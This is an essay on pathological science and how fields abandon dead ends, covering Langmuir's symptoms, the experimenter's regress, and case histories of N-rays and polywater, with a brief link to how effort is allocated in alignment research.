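# Pathological science and how research fields abandon dead ends

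## What pathological science is, and three ways a field can drop an error

Pathological science is a name for research in which honest scientists mislead themselves into studying an effect that does not exist. The American physical chemist Irving Langmuir coined the term in 1953, and people have argued since about whether it describes anything real. The usual examples are N-rays (a radiation that a French physicist announced in 1903), polywater (a supposed new form of water, from the 1960s) and cold fusion (nuclear fusion at room temperature, announced in 1989).

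Dead ends are a broader category than pathological science. A dead end is any line of research that has stopped producing results that hold up or are useful, whether or not people still work on it. Many involve no illusory effect. Researchers leave some dead ends within a year or two, while others keep a core of researchers for decades after most scientists have stopped paying attention, and the reason for the difference is not obvious.

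### Langmuir's talk and his six symptoms

Langmuir gave his talk on December 18, 1953, at General Electric's research laboratory, and never published it. The tape of the talk disappeared, but a poor disk copy later turned up among his papers in the Library of Congress. Robert Hall transcribed it, and General Electric distributed the text as a report in 1968, eleven years after Langmuir's death. It reached a much larger audience when the magazine *Physics Today* printed a version, *Pathological Science* (Langmuir and Hall, 1989), in the year of the cold fusion announcement.

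In the transcript of *Pathological Science*, Langmuir (1953) works mostly from examples. He returns to two of them: the Davis–Barnes effect, in which two Columbia physicists believed they saw alpha particles capture electrons at certain exact voltages, and mitogenetic rays, a supposed radiation from growing plants. He drew six symptoms of pathological science from these and a few other cases.

1. A barely detectable cause produces the full effect, and a stronger cause produces no more. Real causes mostly do more when there is more of them, whereas an observer's expectation stays the same size. One onion root supposedly made a neighbouring root bend, but ten roots did no better than one.
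2. The effect sits at the limit of detection, or appears only in averages over a great many measurements. If an observer cannot be sure whether a faint flash occurred, what he expects to see will tend to settle it. Long runs of weak measurements bring a further danger, because there is always some reason to throw out a doubtful reading, and readings that contradict the theory look more doubtful than the ones that fit.
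3. The researchers claim great accuracy. A faint signal and a precise measurement do not normally go together, so the precision may come from knowing the answer beforehand. Davis and Barnes expected to improve on the best value of the Rydberg constant, which sets the wavelengths of hydrogen's light. They also admitted that they searched near the voltages that theory had already given them.
4. The theory is fantastic and contrary to experience. Past experience is evidence too, and a theory that contradicts it starts with a deficit. When Langmuir objected that a cold apparatus would hold almost no electrons to capture, Davis answered that electrons are waves and so need not be there.
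5. The researchers meet criticism with excuses invented on the spot. If every failed test has its excuse, no test can ever count against the effect.
6. The ratio of supporters to critics climbs to somewhere near 50 percent and then sinks to nothing. Only supporters can reproduce the effect. With a real phenomenon one would expect the knack to spread.

Langmuir's best illustration of the second symptom comes from research on extrasensory perception. Joseph Rhine, a psychologist at Duke University, had people guess 25 cards. Chance alone would give 5 correct guesses, but he reported an average of about 7. Langmuir's nephew and some friends tried the test over many evenings and scored well above 5. They were about to write to Rhine but kept going, and after many more days their average fell to 5. Had they stopped earlier, they would have reported a success to Rhine, while a group with unremarkable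 scores from the start would never have written to him. Rhine also told Langmuir that he had left a large set of low scores out of his published summary because people who disliked him had guessed wrong on purpose. Langmuir was recalling a conversation from some twenty years earlier and was skeptical of the work, so the details deserve some caution, but selective reporting can inflate an average whether or not they are accurate.

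In the question period after the talk, one listener pointed out that the symptoms on Langmuir's list would also fit the tiny shifts in starlight that supported relativity. Langmuir replied that such resemblances were superficial. He had already told another questioner that he did not want to depend on any single symptom. He gave the most weight to how fast a doubtful result cleared up. The first reports that X-rays were electromagnetic waves had looked no better than wishful thinking, he said, but within three or four years physicists were measuring the wavelengths precisely. He conceded that nobody can apply this test while a subject is still growing.

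### Bauer's objection

In 2002 the chemist Henry Bauer, in *‘Pathological Science’ is not Scientific Misconduct*, argued for dropping the phrase. He found several of Langmuir's symptoms in work that scientists respect. High-energy physicists need computers to pull their effects out of background noise. Atomic clocks are claimed to be accurate to ten or more decimal places. Modern cosmology, with its black holes and eleven-dimensional universes, is far removed from experience. Bauer also cites the writer Richard Rhodes, who observed that the symptoms fit the discovery of prions, the infectious proteins for which Stanley Prusiner received a Nobel Prize. Parapsychology and water dowsing, which Langmuir would most have wanted the list to cover, lack the sixth symptom, since they have kept their supporters for decades.

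Bauer's second argument is that if these episodes were pathological, the scientists involved should have departed from their usual way of working, and he finds that they did not. The discoverer of N-rays judged brightness by eye, as he had in his earlier, much-praised work on the speed of X-rays. The polywater and cold fusion researchers also worked as they always had. Stubbornness does not distinguish these cases either, because the biologists who found messenger RNA also kept repeating their failing experiment, sure that they were right. Bauer thinks it is largely luck whether such scientists end up celebrated or ridiculed.

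This seriously weakens the list as a definition. Langmuir assembled it from cases he already believed to be errors and never counted how often sound research shows the same symptoms. A symptom helps identify errors only to the extent that it is more common among them than among real discoveries, and neither he nor Bauer had figures for that. Bauer acknowledged this for the sixth symptom. He knew of no data on how research normally grows, and he guessed that sound fields such as high-temperature superconductivity also boom and then shrink.

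The list works better as a warning. Most of Bauer's counterexamples show only one symptom each, and Langmuir had said he did not rely on any single one. An atomic clock, for example, is very accurate, but its reading is easy to see. A faint effect measured with great precision is stranger than either symptom alone, and it calls for a negative control. This means using the same method on a case where the effect cannot be present, without telling the observer which case is which. Prions are an exception if Rhodes is right that they fit the whole list, and they are a good reason to treat the symptoms as grounds for testing a claim rather than as proof that it is wrong.

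### Degenerating programmes and the experimenter's regress

Philosophers of science have had most to add about the fifth symptom, the ready excuse. In his 1973 BBC radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Imre Lakatos pointed out that good scientists constantly make excuses, often rightly, by adjusting the assumptions around a research programme's central claims to protect them. He judged a programme by whether it went on to predict something new after such adjustments. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to calculate when a comet would return, and it returned as predicted, after both men had died. In Lakatos's contrasting example, Marxists predicted that the working class would grow ever poorer, then added a theory of imperialism to explain why living standards rose. He called a programme degenerating when it only adjusted itself to known facts and no longer successfully predicted new ones.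 He did not think it dishonest to stick with such a programme, provided its record stayed public, because it might recover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* describes one that did. With Lakatos's encouragement, the philosopher Peter Urbach judged that environmental explanations of group differences in intelligence scores were degenerating. Thirteen years later, James Flynn's work on score gains between generations, which were too large for heredity to explain, put the environmental programme ahead.

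The sociologist Harry Collins found a difficulty in the experiments themselves, which he called the experimenter's regress. A good experiment is one that gets the right result, but the experiment is meant to establish what the right result is. This isn't a problem when the answer is already known. If a student measures the boiling point of water at sea level and gets 80°C, we know the thermometer is at fault. But around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to detect gravitational waves with large metal bars, and other groups built bars and found nothing. A good detector would find the waves if there were any to find, but whether there were any was the point in dispute, so the results alone couldn't show whose detectors were good.

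Physicists' standard way out of this regress is to check that the apparatus reproduces something already known, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* lists among the strategies for validating an observation. Weber's critics could send electrostatic pulses of known size into a bar and see whether it registered them. Collins answers that this need not have settled the matter, because Weber could have denied that an electrostatic pulse resembles a gravitational wave. *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Slobodan Perovic, 2017) summarizes Collins as holding that only an agreement reached outside the experimental procedures breaks the circle. Allan Franklin, in *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, objects that the gravitational-wave case is not at all typical of physics. That seems a fair restriction on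 the regress argument, which is strongest where no accepted stand-in for the effect exists. Collins denies ever having argued that replication is impossible or that Weber's critics were irrational.

### Three mechanisms and their signatures

If researchers normally make excuses for failed tests and can always dispute the results, something must still cause them to leave a field. There are three main possible causes, and each should produce a different pattern in who leaves, in what order and how fast.

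The first way is failed replication, in which others try to reproduce a result and do not find it. If this is why researchers abandon an error, they would leave within months or a few years of the negative reports. Newcomers who tried the experiment and found nothing would leave first, because they have little invested. Researchers who had announced confirmations would then withdraw them, and the originators would leave last or not at all. Age would make little difference, and people would leave while funding was still available. Dates are better evidence of this than memories. Lakatos thought that people make up stories of crucial experiments long after they have dropped the theory, and Langmuir's version of the N-ray affair, in which one visitor's trick ended the research, is such a story.

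Funder withdrawal, in which funders stop or refuse to pay for a line of research, should cause a sudden drop in the number of people working on it, with departures clustered around the end of grants. Researchers who need expensive equipment and paid assistants would leave first, while those with tenure, private means or cheap apparatus would carry on. Many of those who leave would not have changed their minds and would return if the funding did. Work should also continue wherever a different funder is still paying.

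Whether funders should act on a judgement like Lakatos's is a separate and harder question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dilemma that his friend Paul Feyerabend put to him. If funders cut off degenerating programmes, they will end some that would have recovered. If the judgement obliges nobody to do anything, it is hard to distinguish from no standard at all. Lakatos said he was appraising programmes, not giving advice, and he seems never to have worked out a fuller answer.

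Generational turnover is a slow way for a field to drop an error. Leading figures retire or die without changing their minds, and newcomers think differently. The field would first run short of students, then its average age would rise, and its most senior members would leave first. If careers last forty years and ages are evenly spread, retirement removes roughly 2.5 percent of the original members each year, so a field with no recruits takes about twenty years to halve. Turnover is therefore too slow to explain a field losing half its people in three years.

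In practice the three will overlap, because failed replications give a funder grounds to stop and students avoid a subject without grants. The order of events therefore matters more than the presence of any one of them. Lakatos offered a rival explanation, that scientists mostly leave a degenerating programme because a progressive one attracts them. If so, a field could empty without a refutation, a budget cut or the deaths of its members.

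### What "abandoned" can mean

A field can abandon an idea in three senses: the mainstream stops believing it, funding ends, or the last believers give up. These events can be decades apart. An account in Nautilus dates the consensus against Weber's claim to 1975, but Weber kept working on the subject after that.

The Allison effect, a magneto-optical method of chemical analysis from 1927 that supposedly revealed new elements, shows the difference between all three. According to Langmuir, the American Chemical Society eventually decided to accept no more papers on it. Yet Hall added in an epilogue to the transcript, apparently in 1968, that Fred Allison was retired and still spending summers and occasional weekends working on the effect with students. An Air Force laboratory was also paying for work on it at another university. One could reasonably say that the field took a few years to drop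 the effect, or more than forty.

The distinction matters to people who allocate effort in alignment research, the technical work meant to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. They have to decide which lines of research deserve more people and which have had enough. Dropping a line too early risks Urbach's mistake, and dropping it too late uses up people who could have worked on something else. If fields usually abandon dead ends because replications fail, it makes sense to fund replications. If they usually do so because funders withdraw support, much depends on the funders' judgement. If it mostly takes a change of generation, the wait is around twenty years, which is longer than many people in alignment expect to have.

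## Case history: N-rays and other effects judged by eye

N-rays are the usual example of a mistaken finding that scientists gave up because others could not reproduce it. The French physicist René Blondlot announced them in the spring of 1903, and within about two years hardly anyone outside his university in Nancy still believed in them. The record is detailed enough to show when attempts to reproduce the rays failed and how much one famous visitor added to those failures.

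### A faint light that seemed to get brighter

Blondlot began by asking whether X-rays are polarized, in which case their effect on a detector would depend on its orientation. His detector was a tiny electric spark, which seemed to brighten at some angles. Blondlot (1905) reports in *"N" Rays* that he then found that a quartz prism bent whatever was brightening the spark. X-rays had never bent in a prism, so he concluded that he had found a new radiation.

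Blondlot soon reported N-rays from gas mantles, sunlight and hardened steel, including a knife from a Merovingian tomb that was apparently still emitting them after more than twelve centuries. He reported that they passed through aluminium, wood and black paper but not water. His colleague Augustin Charpentier reported them coming from the human body, and others reported that chloroform could suppress their emission from a steel bar.

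Almost all of the N-ray work depended on a person in a dark room deciding whether a spark or a patch of phosphorescent paint had become slightly brighter. Langmuir adds that Blondlot told observers to look away from the light. The eye is unsteady under these conditions. In *An Investigation of N-Rays*, Ramsey and Haseman, two physicists in Indiana, reported that their faint spot sometimes brightened and then wandered in a circle, and they stopped trusting direct viewing. In February 1904 Blondlot announced a second kind of N-ray that dimmed the light, so an observer could then count either brightening or dimming as a detection.

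The most ambitious experiment used an aluminium prism. Blondlot shut an electric lamp in an iron lantern with an aluminium window and added wood and black paper so that no ordinary light escaped. A 5 mm slit in wet cardboard let a narrow beam of rays into the prism. A glass prism spreads white light into colours because it bends each wavelength by a different amount, and he believed the aluminium prism did the same to N-rays. To find the separate beams, he moved a 1 mm wide phosphorescent strip sideways and noted where it glowed more. He calculated eight refractive indices (measures of how strongly a material bends a ray), from 1.04 to 1.85. He also measured wavelengths, and thought his errors were no more than 4 percent.

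The slit was far too wide for the precision that observers at Nancy later claimed. In the version that the American physicist Robert Wood saw later that year, the slit was 2 or 3 mm wide and the phosphorescent line about 0.5 mm. The observers said the line changed in brightness when they moved it by less than 0.1 mm. But a 3 mm slit produces beams about 3 mm wide, so two beams a fraction of a millimetre apart would overlap almost entirely, with no dark gap between them. The line was also wide enough to cover several of the supposed bright and dark positions at once. When Wood raised the problem, he was told that this was one of the astonishing properties of the rays.

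Blondlot also had photographs, which he considered objective. He exposed the two halves of a plate to a spark in alternating five-second turns, letting the rays reach the spark for one half and blocking them with a wet screen for the other. He had adjusted the spark by trial and error until it was faint and regular, which he believed made it sensitive to the rays. In about forty experiments, only one plate showed no difference between its halves, and he decided that the spark had doubtless not been sensitive that day. This is a small example of the experimenter's regress, because he accepted that the detector was working only when it gave a positive result.

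Ramsey and Haseman also took photographs, and some of their exposures came out slightly darker on the side that the rays should have reached. They repeated the exposure with a lead plate blocking the rays, a negative control that Blondlot's photographs lacked. The difference remained, so they attributed it to heat or to the screen's uneven glow at the start. On another occasion, after weeks of failure, their spark dimmed whenever they swung a lead screen into the beam. The screen's weight was tilting the table slightly, which changed how the coil that drove the spark vibrated. A French laboratory could have seen a real change in brightness for a similar reason.

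### Wood's three hours in the laboratory

Wood visited in September 1904 and described what happened in a letter to *Nature*, published on September 29. The psychologist Terence Hines reprints the letter in full in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*

In the first demonstration, Wood's hosts said that the spark's brightness changed when a hand blocked the rays. Wood saw no change, and they told him his eyes were not sensitive enough. He then asked them to watch the screen and call out when he put his hand in the way. They were never right. They called bright and dark by turns while he held his hand still, and when he moved it, their calls bore no relation to the movements.

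Wood next removed the prism in the dark, and the reported bright and dark positions did not change. He also asked his hosts to use the phosphorescent screen to tell whether the prism's thin edge was on the left or the right. The experimenter and his assistant failed in all three trials and blamed fatigue.

The last demonstration used a large steel file, which supposedly sharpened an observer's view of some faint luminous circles. Wood held it behind his back and moved his arm toward the screen and away, and his colleague reported the usual changes. The file also supposedly made the hands of a dimly lit clock visible when held in front of the eyes. Wood secretly swapped it for a piece of wood of the same size and shape, and the colleague saw the hands just as well.

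In each test, Wood changed what the rays would be doing, if they existed, without changing what the observers believed about them. The observers reported what they believed. Without the prism, nothing could spread the rays into a spectrum, so the observers must have gotten the positions from another source, most likely their memory of earlier measurements.

Three trials with the prism's edge were enough to rule out the kind of skill the observers claimed, though not a slight ability. If they could have seen the answer 95 percent of the time, they would have missed all three about once in 8,000 tries. Two people guessing together would have missed all three about one time in eight.

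Wood also proposed a better test using two identical sealed screens, one containing wet paper, which supposedly stopped the rays, and the other containing dry paper. One person would choose the screen and keep a record, while another took a dozen or more photographs without knowing which screen was in place. He thought the test would take a day.

### The failures before Wood, and what followed

Papers on N-rays multiplied quickly. Hines counts at least 30 confirmations in less than a year. The Spectator's *Science and Accuracy* (1907), which relied on a newspaper summary of a retrospective analysis by the French psychologist Henri Piéron, gives 176 original papers between 1903 and 1906. MIT Libraries (2011) puts the total at nearly 300 articles by 1906, which may include reviews and commentary. The usual estimate is that about 120 scientists claimed to have detected the rays.

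Failures to replicate were common well before Wood's trip. The German physicist Otto Lummer was publishing on the rays by December 1903, and Wood described Lummer's and Heinrich Rubens's failures to repeat the experiments as well known. Letters about the rays appeared in *Nature* from January 1904. The French work did not slow for at least several months. Ramsey and Haseman's bibliography lists about thirty notes in the French Academy's journal for May and June 1904 alone.

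One reason was that results split along national lines. Ramsey and Haseman remarked that until very recently every successful experimenter had been French, and they could name only one English-speaking exception, F. E. Hackett, who published in Dublin. According to The Spectator, some in France accused the foreign critics of prejudice, and others suggested that only the more sensitive brains of the Latin races could detect the rays. As long as people in France accepted this excuse, they could blame a negative result from Berlin on the German observers, and failed replications could not count against the rays there.

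The observers who failed Wood's tests were the ones who claimed to see the rays. A French translation of his letter appeared in the *Revue scientifique* on October 22, 1904. According to the encyclopedia entry *Blondlot, René-Prosper*, the journal also ran its own inquiry that year and concluded that the positive results came from autosuggestion. The journal proposed a simple blind test in which Blondlot or his assistants would say which of several identical sealed boxes held tempered steel and which held lead. Blondlot refused, saying that the phenomena were far too delicate and that everyone should form an opinion from their own experiments or from confidence in other people's. The Spectator reports that almost no new experiments were published after that.

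Hines quotes the historian Mary Jo Nye's 1980 history of the affair, which found that the French Academy received only one more confirming account in the years that followed. Blondlot retired in 1909 and kept looking for the rays. According to the encyclopedia entry, he eventually recanted, but Hines and The Skeptic's Dictionary both say he persisted, and he reportedly still believed in the rays in 1926.

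### How much depends on Wood's word

The sociologist Malcolm Ashmore argued in *The Theatre of the Blind* (1993) that people have accepted Wood's account too readily. His argument has some merit, because Wood is the only source for what happened in the dark and says he arrived doubtful. Wood gives the number of trials for only one of the tests. His letter names neither the laboratory nor the people in it, although Hines says everyone in the field knew.

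Later accounts of Wood's visit add details that are not in his letter. In the American Physical Society's *September 1904*, Blondlot insists that he sees the same pattern after Wood has removed the prism. In Tes' *Historic Blunders*, the assistant catches Wood putting the prism back, thinks he is removing it, and promptly stops seeing the rays. A reader who knows only these versions will think the visit was a better-documented experiment than it was.

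The verdict on N-rays would hardly change without Wood, though, because the failures in Germany, Britain and Indiana, the impossible precision and the refused box test would remain. The dates only partly support the popular story that his one trick ended the research, and he probably hastened a collapse that was already likely. The last French note in Ramsey and Haseman's list is from July 25, two months before his letter, although later issues may not have reached Indiana. The *Revue scientifique* inquiry took place in the same year, so nobody can cleanly separate its influence from his. Ramsey and Haseman listed Wood's letter in their bibliography and still planned to continue, because they could not believe that men of Blondlot's standing would rush to publish without being certain.

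### Two of Langmuir's other cases

Langmuir did a similar test himself on the Davis–Barnes effect. Bergen Davis and his colleague Barnes, at Columbia, sent alpha particles (helium nuclei) down a tube alongside a stream of electrons. A magnetic field separated out the particles that had captured an electron, and Barnes counted particles by eye, as flashes on a screen. They reported that about 80 percent of the particles captured an electron at certain voltages, and that the capture vanished if the voltage changed by a hundredth of a volt.

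Davis described the work at General Electric in April 1929, and the laboratory considered giving him an electronic counter. Langmuir and his colleague C. W. Hewlett went to see the experiment first, about two days later. In one early comparison, they counted roughly 50 to 70 flashes while Barnes counted 230. Barnes also recorded every count as lasting two minutes, but Langmuir timed some at 70 seconds with a stopwatch.

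Langmuir then whispered voltage changes to Hull, the assistant who controlled the voltage. The first test wasn't truly blind, because Barnes could see Hull sit back in his chair when the voltage was off and he had nothing to adjust. Langmuir then had Hull switch between 325 volts, where there was supposedly a peak, and 320, and adjust just as carefully at both. After that, Barnes's counts were unrelated to the voltage. About half of twelve readings were right, as one would expect from guessing.

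Barnes said that the tube must have been gassy. Davis did not believe Langmuir either, and presented the paper to the National Academy of Sciences a few days later. Langmuir wrote him a 22-page letter and sent a copy to Niels Bohr to pass on to anyone planning a replication, which he says headed off most of that work. Barnes's curves still appeared in the *Physical Review* in 1930. In 1931 the two men published a short note there saying they could not reproduce their results and that suggestion might have influenced the counts. The hidden change of voltage did lead to a withdrawal, but only about two years later, after they had failed to find the effect themselves. Like Wood, Langmuir is the main witness to his own test, but his account has better support because the people he tested later agreed with him in print.

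Research on mitogenetic rays lasted much longer. The Russian biologist Alexander Gurwitsch and others reported the rays from about 1923. The early evidence was that onion roots bent. The effect supposedly passed through quartz but not glass, which suggested ultraviolet light. Researchers later averaged the positions of a hundred roots, or looked for the rays with photoelectric cells and photographic plates. The signal on the plates was barely larger than the natural grain. Langmuir says that fewer than half of those who tried to repeat the work succeeded, yet hundreds of papers appeared and a few were still coming out when he gave his talk thirty years later. His account is brief and hostile, so it is weak evidence for why the work continued.

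The cases still differ in clear ways. Langmuir got into the Columbia laboratory within days, partly because his employer was thinking of giving it expensive equipment. The voltage was easy to change in secret, a reading at the wrong voltage was plainly wrong, and there was only one laboratory to persuade. Dozens of researchers worked on N-rays, but they relied on much the same judgement of brightness, so a failure at Nancy cast doubt on everyone's results. In mitogenetic experiments, onion roots varied for many reasons, so a bad result from one batch was weak evidence about the next. Discrediting one experiment would also have left the other laboratories and methods standing. The difficulty of measurement, the number of researchers and the other features changed together across the three cases, so nobody can tell from them which one mattered most in how long an error lasted.

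### Replication without money or funerals

The collapse of N-ray research mostly fits the pattern of a field ended by failed replication. It came within about a year of the first well-known failures, much too soon for retirements to explain it, and Blondlot was among the last to keep defending N-rays. There is no sign that funders forced anyone to stop. The French Academy had given Blondlot a gold medal for the discovery, and a determined physicist could have continued without a grant, since the basic equipment was a lamp, some cardboard and phosphorescent paint.

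If failed replications had persuaded the French physicists, some of those who had announced confirmations should have withdrawn them, as Davis and Barnes did. The evidence for such withdrawals is weaker than the evidence that the physicists stopped publishing on N-rays. Some may have changed their minds and others may have decided that N-rays had become embarrassing, but the fall in the number of papers does not distinguish between these reasons.

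N-rays are famous partly because they collapsed quickly and because the story about the prism is good. An error that faded over thirty years makes a worse anecdote, so cases like this one probably make failed replication seem to correct errors faster and more reliably than it usually does. The affair also involved little money, and a visitor could test the central claim in an afternoon. It is therefore very weak evidence of how a field responds to failed replications when the experiment takes months and people's salaries depend on the effect.

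## Case history: polywater and the chemical analysis that ended it

Polywater was supposedly a new form of water, thicker and denser than the ordinary kind, that formed inside very fine glass or quartz tubes. Soviet chemists reported it in 1962, and British and American laboratories later made it too. Unlike with N-rays, many careful outsiders who followed the instructions did get a strange liquid, so repeating the experiment could not expose the error. Belief in polywater ended when chemists analysed the liquid and found impurities. By 1973 even its chief advocate agreed that it was ordinary water with impurities in it.

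### A strange liquid in very thin tubes

Nikolai Fedyakin, a chemist in the provincial city of Kostroma, sealed water in glass tubes about 0.003 mm wide. Penny (1990), in *Nothing but a Dirty Film?*, reports that over a month a second column of liquid, about 1.5 mm long and denser than the original water, formed in some of them. Boris Deryagin, who ran a well-known surface-science laboratory in Moscow, took over the work and cut the wait to a few hours. His group placed freshly drawn quartz tubes in water vapour that was slightly too thin to condense as ordinary water, and liquid collected inside them anyway. The method looked very clean because salts stay behind when water evaporates, and chemists believed that quartz, unlike glass, released almost nothing into water.

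The first samples were 10 to 20 percent denser than water. *New Data on Superdense Water*, Deryagin's 1970 report, gave a density of 1.4 grams per cubic centimetre, 40 percent above normal, and a refractive index of 1.48, against 1.33 for ordinary water. The liquid turned glassy at −40°C instead of freezing at zero, and it boiled near 450°C. Deryagin regarded the less dense samples as solutions of the new form in ordinary water. When he passed the vapour through a zone hotter than 700°C, ordinary water came out, and he took this as a sign that the liquid had contained only water.

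An observer with a microscope could measure most of these properties by watching a column of the liquid freeze, expand or bend light. Chemical analysis required much more liquid. A column 1.5 mm long in a tube 0.003 mm wide weighs about ten billionths of a gram, so collecting one milligram would take around 100,000 columns. Brian Pethica's group at Unilever in England confirmed several of Deryagin's findings, but according to Distillations' *The Rise and Fall of Polywater* (2020), their sample was too small for their instruments to determine its composition. Even in 1970, *Time*'s *Doubts about Polywater* put the world's supply at less than a vodka glassful.

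Thin tubes also made contamination more likely. A tube 0.003 mm wide has roughly 30,000 times as much wall per drop of water as a beaker 10 cm wide. A trace of dirt on the wall too small to notice in a beaker could make up a large part of the tube's contents.

### A spectrum that matched no known compound

Deryagin described the liquid at a conference in Nottingham in 1966 and got little response. Interest in the United States grew after the Office of Naval Research noticed the subject in its summaries of European science and held a meeting in February 1969 for American scientists only. Robert Stromberg of the National Bureau of Standards and Ellis Lippincott of the University of Maryland met there and decided to work together. Stromberg had become good at making the liquid, and Lippincott had one of the few spectrometers that could examine such small samples.

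Their paper appeared in *Science* on June 27, 1969. An infrared spectrum shows which frequencies of light a substance absorbs, and these depend on how its atoms vibrate. The team's spectrum matched none of about 100,000 on file. They tested for impurities and found no significant silicon and only traces of sodium. They concluded that the water molecules had joined into a polymer, either in sheets of hexagons or in branching chains, and named it polywater. Physics Today's *Spectra Suggest Anomalous Water is a Stable Polymer of H2O* gives the strength of the proposed bonds as 60 to 100 kilocalories per mole, compared with 4 for the hydrogen bonds in ordinary water.

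The evidence was weaker than it looked. A mixture of several common substances need not match the file spectrum of any one of them. The team had calculated its density of 1.39, which seemed to confirm Deryagin's figure, from the refractive index by assuming that the liquid contained only water. Two other groups told Physics Today that they were suspicious because nobody had used the same tube to make more than one sample. If the tube's surface merely helped water molecules join up, it should have worked repeatedly, whereas a surface that gave off impurities might run out of them. Lippincott answered that using fresh tubes had simply been convenient.

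The paper made polywater famous, and fear of falling behind the Soviet Union brought in money. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) gave Tyco Laboratories in Boston $75,000 to produce polywater in quantity, according to Slate (2013), which interviewed Stromberg. The Navy paid for other work, and CIA agents questioned Stromberg after Deryagin stayed at his house. Nearly 100 papers on polywater came out in 1970.

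### What the analyses found

Denis Rousseau, a young spectroscopist at Bell Labs, and Sergio Porto tried to repeat the part of the 1969 work that involved shining a laser on the sample. The laser burned their polywater to a black char, which should not happen to something made only of hydrogen and oxygen. Their chemical analysis, published in March 1970, found sodium, potassium, chlorine and other elements. *Polywater*, a 1972 Canadian government study by Manning, Adams and colleagues, put the sodium at 20 to 60 percent in material from quartz tubes. It is unclear why Lippincott's team had found only traces.

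At Los Alamos, Sherman Rabideau and Alan Florin found an average of 6 percent boron and 5 percent sodium in their residues. They then dissolved sodium borate in ordinary water and reproduced the raised refractive index, the odd shape of the liquid's surface and the unusual way it cooled. This strengthened the analysis, because finding an impurity does not show that it causes the effect. Rabideau told Physics Today in October 1970 that the burden of proof now lay with those who claimed to have something unusual.

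Rousseau's best-known test began with a Soviet article. Critics had challenged Deryagin to let others analyse his samples, and he had given 25 of them to another institute of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Its chemists found lipids and phospholipids, which also occur in human sweat. According to Time, Rousseau played handball in June 1970, wrung out his T-shirt, evaporated the sweat to a gummy residue and took its infrared spectrum, which closely resembled that of polywater. *Science* published the comparison in January 1971. Penny dates the Soviet analysis to 1968. If so, strong evidence against polywater existed in Russian before the American boom began.

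The sweat test showed that ordinary contamination could produce the spectrum that had seemed to belong to no known substance, but not that every sample contained sweat. The Canadian group made larger quantities by passing water vapour through porous glass, and concluded that their liquid was mainly a solution of silicic acid, a compound of silicon. Different laboratories apparently had different impurities, which may explain why the argument over their source continued after most chemists had stopped believing in the polymer. Quartz dissolves too little to supply all the silica, and according to Penny, the chemist Felix Franks still considered this discrepancy unexplained in 1981.

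Bauer defends the polywater researchers against the charge of sloppiness by saying that the amounts of impurity were too small for the methods of the time to detect. This is hard to reconcile with the analyses of 1970. The samples were so tiny that even a tiny amount of impurity made up a large share of them, and several groups detected it once they used sensitive methods. His claim that the researchers had good reason to trust quartz is better supported.

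The most direct test for the polymer got much less attention than the T-shirt experiment. Heavy water contains deuterium, a form of hydrogen that is about twice as heavy as the usual kind and so vibrates more slowly. If polywater's absorption came from hydrogen atoms held between oxygen atoms, making it from heavy water should have lowered the main frequencies by about a quarter. In May 1971, S. B. Brummer and G. Entine of Tyco, the company that ARPA had paid to mass-produce polywater, reported that the spectrum stayed the same.

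The economist Arthur Diamond wrote in 1988 that neither of the experiments he considered was a crucial test. *Polywater and HPS* (2026) objects that a few experiments can together settle a theory's merits even if none is decisive alone. This view fits polywater better, because the sweat spectrum, the sodium borate solution and the deuterium result each ruled out a different defense of the polymer.

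### Why Deryagin conceded when Blondlot did not

The American proponents backed down first. At a symposium at Lehigh University in 1970, Lippincott said that impurities were a problem in his laboratory and that he was having trouble repeating his earlier results. Stromberg said the new evidence cast serious doubt on the polymer. In *Anomalous Water and Other Polymeric Materials* (August 1971), Lippincott listed six problems with his earlier interpretation and called a polymer extremely unlikely. As an example of how easily a laboratory could fool itself, he reported that his samples kept developing an unfamiliar spectrum, which turned out to belong to sodium trifluoroacetate. His group had used a related acid in unrelated work two years earlier, and enough remained to contaminate samples exposed to the air.

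This was a progress report to ARPA on a $103,340 contract that began on February 1, 1971, two weeks after *Science* had published the sweat comparison. ARPA was therefore still funding Lippincott after he had begun to doubt the result, and he used the money to gather more evidence against it. A loss of funding cannot explain his change of mind, and neither can generational turnover, since the same people who had announced the polymer gave it up within about two years.

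Deryagin held out longer. At Lehigh he said he could not answer for other people's bad results. His best evidence was that the liquid kept its properties after he distilled it from one end of a tube to the other, which should have left most impurities behind. Florin replied that boron can travel with steam, and Rabideau suspected that in such thin tubes some of the liquid had shot along the tube or crept down its walls. As long as Deryagin could call any contaminated sample badly made, his critics faced a version of the experimenter's regress, because a sample counted as good only if it contained pure polywater.

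He conceded in *Nature* in August 1973. Physics Today's *Anomalous water* (1973) reports that his own group had used an electron probe, which identifies elements by the X-rays they give off under an electron beam, and had found silicon or other impurities in even the cleanest samples. In his 1970 report he had welcomed electron-probe images from Lippincott as a clear demonstration that the liquid contained no impurities. He could hardly now call the instrument unsuitable, or blame another laboratory's carelessness for impurities in his own samples.

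Blondlot never faced a result like that. To accept Wood's tests, he had to accept that he and his colleagues had seen changes that were not there. Deryagin could keep most of his observations, since the liquid really was dense and slow to evaporate, and had to give up only his explanation. He also let another institute examine his samples, whereas Blondlot refused the sealed-box test. Temperament and Deryagin's loss of his American allies may have mattered too, and two men are too few to separate these causes. Still, scientists probably abandon an effect more easily when someone can tell them what they were measuring instead.

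### Could theory have ruled polywater out?

Deryagin believed that polywater was more stable than ordinary water, and many critics thought this alone was enough to dismiss it. A more stable form has lower energy, so ordinary water should turn into polywater and release energy. The physicist Richard Feynman remarked afterwards that if polywater existed, there would be an animal that drank water, excreted polywater and lived on the energy without eating.

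Bauer replies that a substance does not change into a more stable form unless there is a feasible way for it to do so. He says that diamond is more stable than graphite, so Feynman's argument would predict organisms that eat graphite and excrete diamonds. Graphite is actually the more stable form at ordinary pressure, but the example still supports his point when reversed. Diamonds turn into graphite extremely slowly because their atoms would have to break strong bonds before they could rearrange, and no known animal lives by turning diamonds into graphite.

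According to the polywater researchers, water vapour became polywater within hours, at about room temperature, on a quartz surface. Quartz is a form of silica, and the chemist Joel Hildebrand pointed out that water and silica have been in contact for millions of years, so it was hard to see why any ordinary water was left. His objection holds even if only freshly made surfaces worked, because rocks crack all the time and expose new ones.

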